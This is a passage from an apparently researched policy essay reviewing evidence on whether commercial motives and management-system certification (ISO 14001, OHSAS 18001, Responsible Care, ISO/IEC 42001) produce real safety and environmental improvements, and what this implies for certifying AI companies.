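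*Translating AI Principles Into Industry Practice* (Bughin, 2023) reports that large companies did more to make AI trustworthy the more uses they had for it and the more they had spent on it. The study links commercial motives with action and social motives with talk, which complicates the warning about surface compliance. Outside pressure similarly led to less follow-through on chief executives' long-term pay plans. But Bughin measured the incentives firms faced, not the arguments employees made. The findings are also correlations based on executives' reports, and companies that rely heavily on AI may simply face more competition and have more staff who can carry out a policy.

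His result and the complaint that competition over responsibility is undefined could both be true. A company that loses sales when its model makes mistakes has to fix the model, but a company competing only to look responsible may just need a good announcement. One engineer told Metcalf and colleagues that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results".

Consultants' surveys also find that companies adopt more responsible-AI measures than they carry out. BCG, which advises companies on AI, found in 2025 that more companies were working on responsible AI, but most were doing so in a "surface-level manner". The most advanced companies do not justify the work by profit alone. In a survey by MIT Sloan and BCG, 73% of these leaders treated responsible AI as part of their corporate social responsibility efforts. The broader view may have helped these companies succeed, or they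 may have taken it because they could afford to.

### Better than nothing?

Defenders of the business case can accept most of this criticism and still ask what would have happened if staff had not argued from profit. The participant from the manufacturer told Wang and colleagues that advocates never achieve the radical change they want, but that teams would ignore them if they didn't compromise. Another participant pointed out that revenue pays the people who fix the problems. Two others said that even a show of responsibility can make room for real action later. Metcalf and colleagues criticize how companies handle ethics, but concede that presenting it in terms the industry knows is partly sensible, because this brings in the engineers and managers whose help the work requires.

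The defence of arguing from profit is strongest when the money would not otherwise have gone to safety. Ali and colleagues report that ethics entrepreneurs sometimes tried to persuade product teams to pay for fairness work from their own project budgets. If they succeed, the company does more safety work and no other control loses funding. But if the profit argument decides how a fixed safety budget is divided, a control that protects outsiders may lose its funding, as in the invented example of five controls. The published interviews rarely include details of which budget the money came from, so we can't tell from them how often a business case adds safety work and how often it replaces one kind with another.

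Responsible-AI work can also get support without a business case. One of Wang and colleagues' participants found that appealing to people's morals often worked. A few of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed described companies that required an impact assessment early in development and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval, so staff did not have to argue for a review of each new product. Leaders may well have introduced those rules for business reasons, but they also covered products whose managers saw no profit in a review.

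### Little evidence from frontier labs

Hardly any of this research comes from frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Most of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed focused on older kinds of machine learning, such as systems that predict or classify, rather than generative AI. The reviewers call for research inside OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, where the pace and stakes may make staff and managers behave differently.

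Roberts and Zarrin (2025), in *From Values to Frameworks*, interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human oversight, and gave them three hypothetical dilemmas set in manufacturing. Most seldom reasoned from responsible-AI values such as fairness or privacy, and many referred to the law, company policy or business practice. One software engineer placed responsibility on the people who use a tool, and asked whether a note-taking program would be at fault if someone planned a robbery with it. A business case for safety would be familiar to people who think this way, but it would give them little reason to consider harm that their customers cause to others. The study was small, and participants responded to hypothetical cases.

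The arguments that worked elsewhere may also be harder to use for the most severe risks. An employee who wants a test for bias can point to many public failures. Dangerous-capability testing is meant to prevent disasters that are rare or have never happened, so there are few such failures to cite, and the kind of proof James had to find would be even harder to get. Lab employees may not need that proof if their managers already worry about those disasters, but researchers have barely begun to ask employees about this.

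## Do firms that certify to please customers carry out the standard?

A company that hopes to win customers by being safe needs a way to prove its safety to them. Outside AI, the usual proof is a certificate from an independent auditor. Two of the most popular management system standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). By 2014 more than 1.1 million organisations were using ISO 9001, which covers quality, and by 2013 more than 285,000 companies had adopted ISO 14001, which covers the environment. Many of them certified for commercial reasons, so researchers can study what staff do after a company adopts a policy for such reasons, which the interviews with AI practitioners rarely cover. These studies measure the effect of customers' demands and other incentives, not the effect of arguments made to managers.

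### How certification works

ISO 14001 and ISO 9001 govern how a firm runs its processes, not the results it achieves. ISO 14001 follows the Deming cycle of plan, do, check and act. A firm lists the ways it affects the environment, such as its use of energy and water, and sets objectives. It builds these into everyday work through training, written instructions and clear duties. Then it measures its performance and audits itself. Finally, it corrects whatever went wrong and looks for the cause. ISO 9001 applies a similar approach to the quality of products and services.

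Because the firm chooses its own objectives, it can follow every step of the standard and still set easy ones. Following the standard therefore doesn't show that certified firms pollute less or have fewer accidents.

ISO writes the standards but does not certify anyone. A firm hires a certification body, whose auditors read the firm's documents, talk to its staff and look for "non-conformities", places where the firm departs from the standard. A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return for shorter surveillance visits, usually once a year, and do a fuller audit before the certificate is renewed. National accreditation bodies are supposed to supervise the certification bodies.

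*What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* (Iatridis and Kesidou, 2018) lists several weaknesses in the certification process. The firm chooses and pays its auditor, so it can look for a lenient one. Auditors may lack technical knowledge or may not want to upset a client, and accreditation bodies may not supervise them closely. The owner of a small Greek company recalled that his auditor admitted her questions about written procedures were a burden to him. He didn't ask why she said so: "she came, got her money, got my certification".

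In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), Olivier Boiral studied nine certified organisations in Canada and described their adoption of the standard as ceremonial. They displayed their conformity to outsiders while much of their daily work went on separately from the official system. Meyer and Rowan had predicted this separation, which they called decoupling, thirty years earlier. Nine cases are enough to establish that decoupling happens under ISO 14001, but not how often it happens or which firms are most prone to it.

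### Customers who check

In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) found that ISO-certified firms in China choose strategically how closely to follow the standard. Firms complied more closely when their customers cared about the standard and monitored them, and when they expected those customers to penalize them for falling short.

Christmann and Taylor measured compliance by asking managers how much staff used the standard's documents in daily practice and whether the firm changed those documents just before an external audit. Last-minute changes suggest that the firm keeps the documents for show, because a firm that relied on them would update them whenever the work changed.

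Customers can give a firm a commercial reason to certify without giving it one to comply. In the invented budget of five controls, a procurement certificate cost 30 and brought the company 75. Suppose half of the cost pays for the audit and the paperwork, and the other half for doing what the paperwork describes. Skipping the second half saves 15. If customers who found out would take all their business elsewhere, the company would lose 75, so skipping is profitable only if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If they would cut their orders by a fifth, the company would lose 15, and skipping would be profitable unless discovery was certain. If customers want the certificate but don't care whether the company follows the standard, the company would lose nothing if they found out.

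On this reasoning, customers' preferences, monitoring and sanctions depend on one another to be effective. A buyer gives a supplier little incentive to comply if it inspects but never acts on the results, or if it threatens to leave but never inspects. The example leaves out firms that save money by following the standard, which have a reason to comply whatever their customers do.

A weakness of the Chinese evidence is that managers reported on their own firms. Managers whose customers check have more reason to claim that staff use the procedures every day. If they exaggerated more than other managers did, monitoring would look more effective than it is. Demanding customers may also choose suppliers that were already well run.

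### Forty-five firms in Greece

Iatridis and Kesidou did more to verify what managers told them. They interviewed managers and owners at 45 ISO 14001-certified small and medium-sized manufacturers in Attica, the region around Athens. Greece was in a depression at the time. Its economy shrank by about a quarter from 2009 onwards, yet the number of ISO 14001 certificates rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013.

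The interviewers asked about each step of the Deming cycle and requested evidence that auditors also use, such as records of corrective actions, minutes of management reviews and performance indicators. They counted a firm as a substantive adopter only if its managers answered every question positively and produced documents to support their answers.

About 65% of the firms were symbolic adopters. They had done most of the planning in the standard but little of the rest. All of them had an environmental policy, a list of their effects on the environment and a set of objectives. But they either failed to keep up with changes in environmental law or collected no data on what they had done to meet their objectives, and they updated their documents at the last minute to pass the audit. One environmental manager called the standard very bureaucratic and said that firms had to adopt it "to play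 the game the market requires".

Interviewees' reasons for certifying help to explain the difference. Some gave more than one, so the groups overlap.

| Reason for certifying | Interviewees | Outside checks they described | What the firms did |
|---|---|---|---|
| To compete for public contracts | Most | Government lacked the knowledge and resources to monitor | Little interest in carrying out the standard |
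| Pressure from business customers or competitors | 28 | Customers asked for the certificate | Treated it as box-ticking |
| To sell abroad | 8 | Foreign partners constantly assessed performance | All 8 carried it out |
| To cut costs and raise profits | 10 | None needed | 8 of the 10 carried it out |

The eight exporters and the eight firms seeking efficiency add up to 16, the number of substantive adopters, and both groups had commercial motives. None of the managers who wanted lower costs gave an ethical reason, and the researchers concluded from the first interviews that ethical motives were not significant in their sample. The simple claim that commercial motives produce symbolic adoption therefore fails here, because those motives explain the substantive adopters as well as the symbolic ones.

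The exporters had customers who did not trust them. One manager said some countries required ISO 14001 because the crisis had damaged confidence in Greek firms. Partners there kept assessing his company's performance, he said, so "there is no room for not complying". In Greece, by contrast, 32 interviewees said most public employees who dealt with the standard didn't know enough about it. Many firms saw public contracts as their main hope of survival. The government required a certificate to bid but didn't check the work behind it, and many firms got certified.

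Firms that wanted to cut costs did not need an inspector, because a firm that skips an energy-saving procedure loses the saving. They reported benefits from reusing by-products, recycling and using less energy. The business case works best for savings like these, but it may not extend to pollution that is expensive to prevent. A firm that chooses its own objectives can meet all of them, and keep excellent records, without taking on a problem that would cost money to solve.

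Company size may instead explain some of the pattern. Of the 19 medium-sized firms, 11 were substantive adopters, compared with 5 of the 26 small ones. In most small firms one person, often the owner, was responsible for the standard, so some may have lacked the staff to do more. The 65% may also be too low. Auditors from the certification bodies had encouraged the firms to take part, and Iatridis and Kesidou acknowledge that this may have led some to present themselves too favourably.

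### Is more outside pressure always better?

Earlier research disagreed about whether outside pressure leads firms to follow ISO 14001 or merely to display it. Iatridis and Kesidou suggest that the relationship may not be linear. Pressure within Greece was weak, and most firms adopted the standard only symbolically, but some that were determined to compete abroad followed it properly. They also cite research on countries with strict environmental rules and active watchdog groups, where firms gain little extra efficiency or distinction from certifying and so may not bother. Pressure from abroad might therefore affect a firm most when it comes from a country with weak institutions and wants to sell in one with strong institutions.

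This is plausible, but the Greek interviews can be explained more simply. The exporters' own government put only weak pressure on them, but their customers abroad put strong pressure on them, and they complied. When firms are compared by what their own buyers demanded and checked, the results resemble those from China. The study also didn't measure how strong the pressure on each firm was, so it could not have shown a curve.

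Iatridis and Kesidou conclude that a firm's own priorities can matter more than the quality of its audits. That seems right for the firms that were saving money, but it is less convincing for the exporters, whose foreign partners did the checking that Greek auditors had failed to do.

### Early and late adopters

If a standard spreads because more and more customers ask for it, the firms that adopt it last may be the least interested in using it. Iatridis, Kuznetsov and Whyman (2016), in *SMEs and Certified Management Standards*, tested this on small and medium-sized firms in the same part of Greece. They sent a questionnaire to 489 firms certified to ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 (a standard for health and safety at work) and received 178 usable replies. Unlike the interviewed firms, most of these were in services or trade.

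The researchers asked Christmann and Taylor's two questions and averaged the answers into a commitment score from 1 to 5. The mean was 2.78, slightly below the middle of the scale. Managers were evidently willing to admit in an anonymous survey that their firms did not follow the standards very closely.

Firms that had adopted the three standards earlier reported more commitment and gave more weight to efficiency and to a belief in social responsibility. Later adopters gave more weight to pressure from customers and the market, and to what the researchers call mimetic motives, such as improving relations with authorities and campaign groups. Iatridis and colleagues infer that self-regulation without sanctions weakens as more firms join. If they are right, certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the equivalent standard for AI management, could mean less as more buyers routinely ask for it.

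This inference is uncertain because a survey taken at one time cannot show whether firms were keener from the start or improved with practice. Iatridis and colleagues cite a suggestion that commitment grows with experience. The sample would also have missed early adopters that lost interest and gave up one of their certificates. The survey covered only one region of one country, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

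The study's main statistical model is also not quite suited to this question, because it uses motives and commitment to predict how many years a firm had been certified. Somebody who buys from certified firms would want to predict commitment, and the paper's table of correlations is more useful for that.

| Motive for certifying | Average importance (1 to 5) | Correlation with commitment |
|---|---|---|
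| Efficiency, sales and financial results | 3.37 | 0.25 |
| Belief in social responsibility | 3.31 | 0.23 |
| Relations with authorities, campaign groups and the local community, and EU requirements | 2.96 | 0.04 |
| Pressure from customers, other companies and the market | 2.11 | −0.21 |

Firms that certified under pressure from customers and the market were somewhat less committed, while firms that wanted better financial results were somewhat more committed. These relationships are weak. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation between firms, so a customer who knows why a firm certified can infer little about how well it follows the standard. Belief in social responsibility predicted commitment no better than the hope of financial gain did.

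The negative correlation for customer pressure may also reflect two opposite effects. The researchers combined customers' requirements, the demands of the domestic market and access to international markets into one score. In the interviews, firms that certified to export followed the standard, while firms responding to customers at home mostly did not. Because the score does not separate export from domestic pressure, it cannot show whether it matters if customers check.

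Managers' accounts of their motives deserve less trust than their accounts of their practices. Iatridis and colleagues conclude that small firms certify more because of outside pressure than for efficiency or on principle. Yet managers rated pressure from customers and the market well below the other three motives. Perhaps they preferred to remember a more flattering reason, especially if the decision was made years earlier. Or perhaps the conclusion is wrong, and outside pressure mainly distinguishes late adopters from early ones without being most firms' main reason for certifying.

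### Staff who write their own rules

Even a company with demanding customers relies on its staff to follow the procedures. In *Making Standards Stick* (2012), Kurt Sandholtz compared how two groups of engineers responded to ISO 9000, the family of quality standards that includes ISO 9001. One group resisted a drive to make its work conform to the standard, while the other developed and followed its own, stricter version.

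Two cases are too few to show what made the difference, but they count against the view that professionals simply dislike formal rules, since the second group took on more rules than it had to. Engineers may put up with a demanding procedure if they helped to write it and can see which mistakes it prevents, and resent an easier one that management imposes with an audit date already set.

An argument that persuades a manager may therefore do little to motivate the people who carry out the work. "We need this certificate to bid for contracts" is a good reason for a director to pay an auditor. It gives an engineer a reason to have the forms ready on the day of the audit, but not to fill them in carefully between audits. Kate offered to help product teams make a better product, which gave her colleagues a reason that still applied after a project was approved.

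The Greek firms that followed ISO 14001 had also adapted it to their own needs to some extent, and their managers ran frequent internal audits without waiting for the annual visit. One manager said that some requirements called for large, slow changes that "cannot take place overnight". A firm that starts preparing shortly before an audit has no time to make them, whatever it writes in its documents.

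### What customers would have to look at

Iatridis and colleagues advise managers choosing business partners not to rely on certification alone, but to ask how the standard works in practice. A hospital buying an AI system could request the kinds of evidence that the interviewers in Attica asked for: records of the problems the supplier found and what it did about them, and minutes showing that senior managers discussed the results. These are harder to produce at the last minute than a policy, particularly if the buyer asks for a year of them.

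None of the researchers in China or Greece watched people at work to see whether they followed the procedures, so even the stricter Greek test may have counted some firms as substantive adopters because they kept good records. Unannounced visits and interviews with ordinary employees would provide better evidence. Iatridis and Kesidou mostly spoke to one person per firm, usually the person responsible for the standard, and they note that middle managers and other employees might have given a different account.

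Customers who check their suppliers choose what to check, and most will start with whatever could hurt them. A buyer cares more about whether a supplier's parts are sound than about what the supplier puts into a river. The Greek exporters are an encouraging exception, because their foreign partners wanted evidence of environmental performance even though much of the benefit goes to other people. Those partners presumably had regulators or customers of their own who cared about pollution. If nobody further along the supply chain cares about a harm, a company can satisfy even its most demanding customers without reducing it.

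## Are certified firms safer or cleaner than uncertified ones?

Researchers have used injury records, emissions reports and accident databases to study whether certified firms injure fewer people or pollute less than uncertified ones. They measure what happens after a firm certifies or joins an industry code, whatever its managers' reasons. Their results therefore bear on the commercial incentive to certify, not on the arguments made for certifying.

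### Why a simple comparison misleads

Suppose that sites certified to a safety standard have 3 injuries a year per 100 workers, while uncertified sites have 5.4. Some or all of this gap may exist because careful firms are more willing to certify, since they have less to change. Researchers call this a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from which firms choose to certify rather than from what certifying does. If dangerous firms instead certify to look safe, certified firms may have more injuries than others even though certifying made them safer.

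One remedy is to compare changes instead of levels, a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (certified after − certified before) − (uncertified after − uncertified before)

If injuries per 100 workers fell from 4 to 3 at the certified sites and from 6 to 5.4 at the others, the estimated effect of certification is a reduction of 0.4, the difference between the two falls. The gap between the groups is now 2.4 injuries, but 2 of those existed before anyone certified. The estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the certificate. They would not have if, for instance, a new director brought in both the standard and safer machines.

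Matching is another remedy. Some researchers pair each certified site with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and past record. Others use such traits to estimate how likely each site was to certify, then compare sites with similar odds. Matching can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, such as how much a manager cares about safety. Some researchers therefore look for an "instrument", something that makes firms more likely to certify but doesn't otherwise affect the outcome, though good instruments are hard to find.

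### Injuries at work

The most encouraging results concern OHSAS 18001, the health and safety standard. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined 1995 to 2016 records from some of the world's largest certification bodies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Even before certification, American workplaces that certified had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Using matching and difference-in-differences, the researchers estimated that certification then reduced the number of cases by 20%, and reduced cases serious enough for the worker to be moved to another job or put on restricted duties by 24%.

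A buyer benefits from both effects, because certified suppliers are safer on average whether or not certification made them safer. A government that required every firm to certify could expect the 20% at most, and perhaps less, because that figure comes from firms that wanted to certify.

The research compared roughly 300 certified workplaces with others that chose not to certify, which is not enough to support the claim by BSI, a certification company, that it "conclusively" proved such a standard leads to safer workplaces. The injury figures may also be inaccurate, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics did not verify the records that employers supplied, according to GAO, the US government's audit office. A firm eager to show that its new system works might record fewer minor injuries, which would exaggerate the benefit, while one that taught its workers to report every injury would look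 worse than it was.

*OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014) measures safety by violations of safety regulations in government records, which employers don't report themselves. It follows 211 listed American manufacturers that certified between 1999 and 2011. Two years before certifying, these firms had 0.089 violations per 10,000 employees, compared with 0.641 in their industries, so most of the difference between certified firms and the rest existed beforehand. In the two years up to certification, their records improved more than those of similar firms. The researchers matched firms on industry, size and profitability rather than on earlier violations, because they didn't have the resources to collect safety data on every listed company. Violations are also only an indirect measure of danger, and the number recorded depends on how often inspectors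 visit.

Sales at the same firms grew faster than at matched firms in the year after certification, by a median of 2.6 percentage points, but not while they were preparing for it. We would expect this timing if customers were responding to the certificate. Safety improved earlier, while the firms were putting the standard into practice. So for these firms the business case for certification seems to have been sound, and pursuing it was compatible with real safety work.

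ISO 9001, the quality standard, may also make work a little safer, although that isn't its purpose. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, analysed a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. Injury rates fell slightly at companies that adopted the standard, but the total cost of injuries did not, possibly because the injuries they prevented were mostly minor and cheap. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compares 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and reports that a 1% increase in ISO 9001 certificates was associated with 0.04% fewer injuries per worker. On that estimate, a country that doubled its certificates would have about 3% fewer injuries. But national figures can't show whether the improvement happened at the certified firms.

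### Minor accidents and deaths in Spain

Research in Spain is less favourable to OHSAS 18001. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey in which managers at 5,147 organisations reported their accidents over two years. Certification was most common in dangerous industries. Across 51 industries, the share of certified firms had a correlation of about 0.62 with the rates of both minor and serious accidents.

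The Spanish correlation is compatible with the American finding that safer workplaces certify, because it compares whole industries, while Viswanathan and colleagues compared similar workplaces. For example, construction firms may need a certificate more than schools do, and the safer construction firms may be the ones that get it.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
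|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

After adjusting for industry and size, Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found a small association between certification and fewer minor accidents, and no significant association for serious ones. The figures for deaths are the least reliable of the three, though they look alarming. The averages appear to give each firm's rate equal weight, so one death at a firm with five employees would count as 200 per 1,000, and a handful of such deaths could produce the whole gap between certified and uncertified firms. The researchers' model of fatal accidents was no longer statistically significant once it included industry and size. The survey had no figures from before the firms certified, so it cannot show whether any of them improved.

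Tests of ISO 45001, the newer standard based on OHSAS 18001, have so far been weaker. *Enhancing OSH Performance* reports that certified organisations had lower injury rates and fewer deaths than uncertified ones in a sample of 100. This may be because safer organisations were more likely to certify, as they were in the American research on the older standard.

### Pollution under ISO 14001

Studies of the environmental standard disagree more. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash analysed more than 3,000 American facilities that the government regulated as major air polluters. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones, even after the researchers accounted for past emissions and tried to correct for selection. Potoski and Prakash considered the standard's monitoring and sanctions weak, so the result counts against the view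 that a standard needs strong enforcement to do any good.

Other researchers found no significant difference overall between certified and uncertified facilities. When they measured how well each certified facility had put the standard into practice, they found that only those that had done so well performed better than uncertified ones. An average across all certified facilities can therefore hide a benefit, and results will vary with the share of them that follow the standard well.

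Yin and Schmeidler (2009), in *Why do standardized ISO 14001 environmental management systems lead to heterogeneous environmental outcomes?*, offer the same explanation for the unstable findings. They surveyed all American certificate holders and found that facilities were more likely to report environmental improvements if they had made the standard part of daily operations, and also if their systems included ways of managing performance. However, managers reported both the practices and the results, so those who wanted to make their facilities look good could have exaggerated both.

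Comparing good implementers with uncertified firms also raises another form of the selection problem, because a well-run factory that keeps its procedures up to date might have fixed its leaks without the standard. The comparison does show that a buyer can learn little from the certificate alone. If the 65% share of symbolic adopters that Iatridis and Kesidou found in Greece were typical, a buyer who picked a certified firm at random would usually get one with no advantage over an uncertified competitor.

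### A code without inspectors

An industry can also write its own code. The American chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most of the public didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. Each company's reputation therefore depended partly on how its competitors behaved, so the business case for Responsible Care was made for the industry as a whole.

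The Chemical Manufacturers Association made the code a condition of membership. The code contained more than 100 management practices on matters such as pollution prevention, plant safety and emergency planning, but members set their own targets. Every year each company assessed itself and sent in a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

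In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether industry self-regulation works without penalties. They used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 facilities, owned by about 1,500 firms, for 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then predicted each facility's emissions from its size and branch of industry, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

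Larger and better-known firms were more likely to belong to the programme, as one would expect given that they have more reputation to lose, and so were firms that polluted more than similar firms. Members did not improve faster than non-members after joining. In some of the statistical models they improved more slowly, but that difference was not significant when King and Lenox compared each firm or facility with itself over time. That comparison relies only on firms that joined or left during the period, so it was based on little data. The safest reading is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress on emissions.

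The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully have told its neighbours that emissions had fallen sharply since Responsible Care began. But after 1990 non-members improved faster than they had before, while members kept improving at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may even have helped reduce emissions by drawing critics' attention to non-members.

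They also explain how a code can protect poor performers. When every company displays the same commitment, outsiders find it harder to tell which ones perform poorly, and a company that has an accident can point to its membership as evidence that it was not negligent. A fishing community that restricts its own catch benefits directly by getting more fish, whereas chemical companies wanted to protect a shared reputation, which their association could do by changing what people thought about pollution without changing the pollution.

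### Fewer accidents, more pollution

King and Lenox left accidents out of their measure because they are too rare to show much about any one firm. Two economists later assembled data on 2,963 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001, which was enough to study accidents across the industry. They estimated that taking part in Responsible Care prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Because firms chose whether to join, they used regulatory pressure over pollution, which pushed firms to join, as an instrumental variable. Matching gave a much smaller estimate of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

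The same economists found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. The code covered both plant safety and pollution prevention, and in this period nobody outside the companies had to verify either. But an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and may kill its workers, while much of the harm from steady toxic emissions falls on people who live nearby.

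This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the plants differed in other ways and the estimates depend on the instrument. It does fit the theory behind the hypothetical budget of five controls, in which a profit-seeking manager buys the controls whose benefits stay inside the company. A joint commitment to be responsible may lead a company to shift from unprofitable to profitable safety work.

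### Did outside audits fix the code?

The industry responded to the criticism by changing the programme's leaders, introducing outside verification and designing a system to discipline and help companies that fell short, according to Andrew King in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. The American Chemistry Council now advertises the audits in *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry* with the words "Don't just take our word for it."

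King believed the changes had worked. He cited a 2005 article he wrote with Lenox and Ann Terlaak, *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, as evidence that members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that were reducing toxic waste. But outside certification became mandatory only in 2005, so the article could not have measured the full requirement's effect.

Two studies using later data found no clear benefit from certification. In *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, Li, Khanna and Vidovic compared members with non-members across 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and found that mandatory certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* reports no discernible average effect on emissions at 821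 plants over the same years.

Accidents are so rare that a real but modest improvement could easily go undetected. Emissions are reported every year, so the lack of any clear change in them is more informative. As with ISO 14001, an auditor can approve a company's procedure for setting targets even if the targets are easy. The Greek exporters' foreign customers, by contrast, kept assessing the exporters' performance and could take their orders elsewhere.

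### Security technology in hospitals

In information security, as in AI safety, a company may not know that it has failed. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Corey Angst and colleagues, 2017) studied more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. It was less effective at hospitals the researchers classed as symbolic adopters, and more effective where security had become part of ordinary routines, though the benefit took time to appear.

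The researchers used a statistical model to infer which hospitals were symbolic adopters from characteristics such as size, age and whether the hospital was run for profit. They did not observe staff using the technology. Smaller hospitals may have suffered breaches for other reasons, such as having fewer security specialists. Better technology can also reveal breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed, which makes a more careful hospital look worse. Even so, the result agrees with the research on ISO 14001, where the benefit depended on how well staff carried out what the organisation had adopted.

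No comparable before-and-after study seems to have tested whether certification to ISO 27001, the information security standard, reduces breaches. A buyer who treats that certificate as evidence of fewer breaches is extrapolating from other standards.

### When does certification go with better results?

The results are easier to reconcile if we ask whether the harm happens often enough to measure, whether outsiders check the work, and whether the harm also costs the firm money.

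| Outcome | Easy to measure? | Did outsiders check? | Did the harm cost the firm? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries, OHSAS 18001 (US) | Yes, but employers keep the records | Auditors checked the system | Yes, in compensation and lost work | About 20% fewer |
| Accidents, Responsible Care to 2001 | Only across many plants | No | Yes, in damage and lost production | Fewer, by an uncertain amount |
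| Toxic emissions, Responsible Care to 2001 | Yes, in yearly reports | Not through the programme | Mostly no | No better, perhaps worse |
| Toxic emissions, Responsible Care from 2005 | Yes, in yearly reports | Auditors checked the system | Mostly no | No clear change |
| Pollution, ISO 14001 | Partly | Auditors checked the system | Only where waste was expensive | Mixed |

These results best fit the explanation that firms reduce the harms that cost them money. Members of Responsible Care reduced accidents without outside audits, but they made no special progress on emissions, even though anyone could look up the figures. Adding auditors later did not clearly change that. The mixed results for ISO 14001 also make sense if some pollution is waste that costs the firm money and some only bothers the neighbours. But the table has only five rows, and it is easy to find an explanation after seeing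 the results. The researchers also used different methods, so some of the variation may come from how they measured the outcomes.

Outside checks probably help most when the person checking cares about the result and can punish a bad one. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the American nuclear industry's programme, which was backed by a government regulator that could shut down a plant. They hypothesize that an industry code may need sanctions from "informed outsiders", though they warn against drawing general conclusions from a single case. The evidence after 2005 suggests that being informed matters as well as being an outsider, since an outside auditor can still learn little about how much a plant pollutes.

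### Rare and severe AI harms

None of the three conditions holds well for the worst harms AI might cause, such as a model helping someone build a weapon that kills thousands of people.

These harms are too rare for us to judge a certificate by counting them. Suppose each of ten labs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing such a disaster in a given year, and a certificate would halve it. After ten years, the chance of no disaster would be about 90% without the certificate and 95% with it. Ten years without a disaster would therefore be almost no evidence that the certificate worked. Researchers could study chemical accidents because there were thousands of plants, but only a few companies develop the most capable models.

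Outsiders could in principle check whether a model is safe, but customers would struggle to do so because they cannot inspect a complex model. They can notice that a model is slow or gives wrong answers, but they have little reason to test whether it would help a stranger make a weapon.

An AI company would bear only some of the harm from a disaster involving its models. A lab blamed for a disaster could lose its customers and face ruinous lawsuits. But an explosion at a chemical plant always damages the plant, whereas a model still works after somebody misuses it, and investigators may never trace the harm to the company that made it. Theft of a model's weights is a partial exception, because the company loses control of something valuable even if the thief's later victims bear most of the harm.

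A lab can still measure more frequent events that might be related to a disaster, such as how often testers get past a filter or how quickly security staff detect a simulated break-in. Improvement on these measures would be better evidence than a certificate alone. In the Spanish figures, however, certified firms reported fewer minor accidents but not fewer deaths, so someone would have to show that the frequent failures and the catastrophic ones have the same causes.

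The research on workplace injuries applies better to everyday AI failures, such as service outages and leaks of customers' data. These happen often enough for researchers to count, and they lead to customer complaints and lost business. If certification improves anything at AI companies, it is most likely to reduce failures like these, and researchers could detect the reduction.

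## What does an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate show about an AI company?

In December 2023, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, and it follows the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO 14001. As with the older standards, private firms certify organisations against it. The certification market is still young. According to CEPA, a think tank, Britain's accreditation service approved its first certifier for the standard, BSI, only in January 2026.

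### What the company has to do

The standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC, 2023), requires a company to decide which of its activities the management system will cover and to record that decision in writing. The company also identifies its roles. A "producer" develops or tests AI systems, a "provider" offers them to others, and many companies do both. Senior managers adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities.

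The company then assesses its risks, decides how much risk it will accept, and chooses what to do about the rest. For systems that could seriously affect people, it must also carry out an impact assessment, a documented process for identifying, evaluating and addressing effects on individuals, groups and societies. This is the most promising part of the standard for reducing external harm, because it makes the company consider people who will never be its customers, which a business case doesn't require.

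*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The company compares this list with its own controls and writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives a reason for including or excluding each one. The company may leave out controls on the annex's list and add others, but the statement must include every risk it has identified and what it does about each. For example, a lab that decides its model might help somebody build a weapon must record that risk and name a control for it.

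Like ISO 14001, the standard lets a company choose its own targets, so it doesn't require a model to reach any particular level of safety. Suppose two labs test whether users can trick a model into giving dangerous instructions. One releases a model only if fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts succeed, while the other accepts 1 in 10. If both labs justify their limits, run the tests and keep the records, an auditor could certify both.

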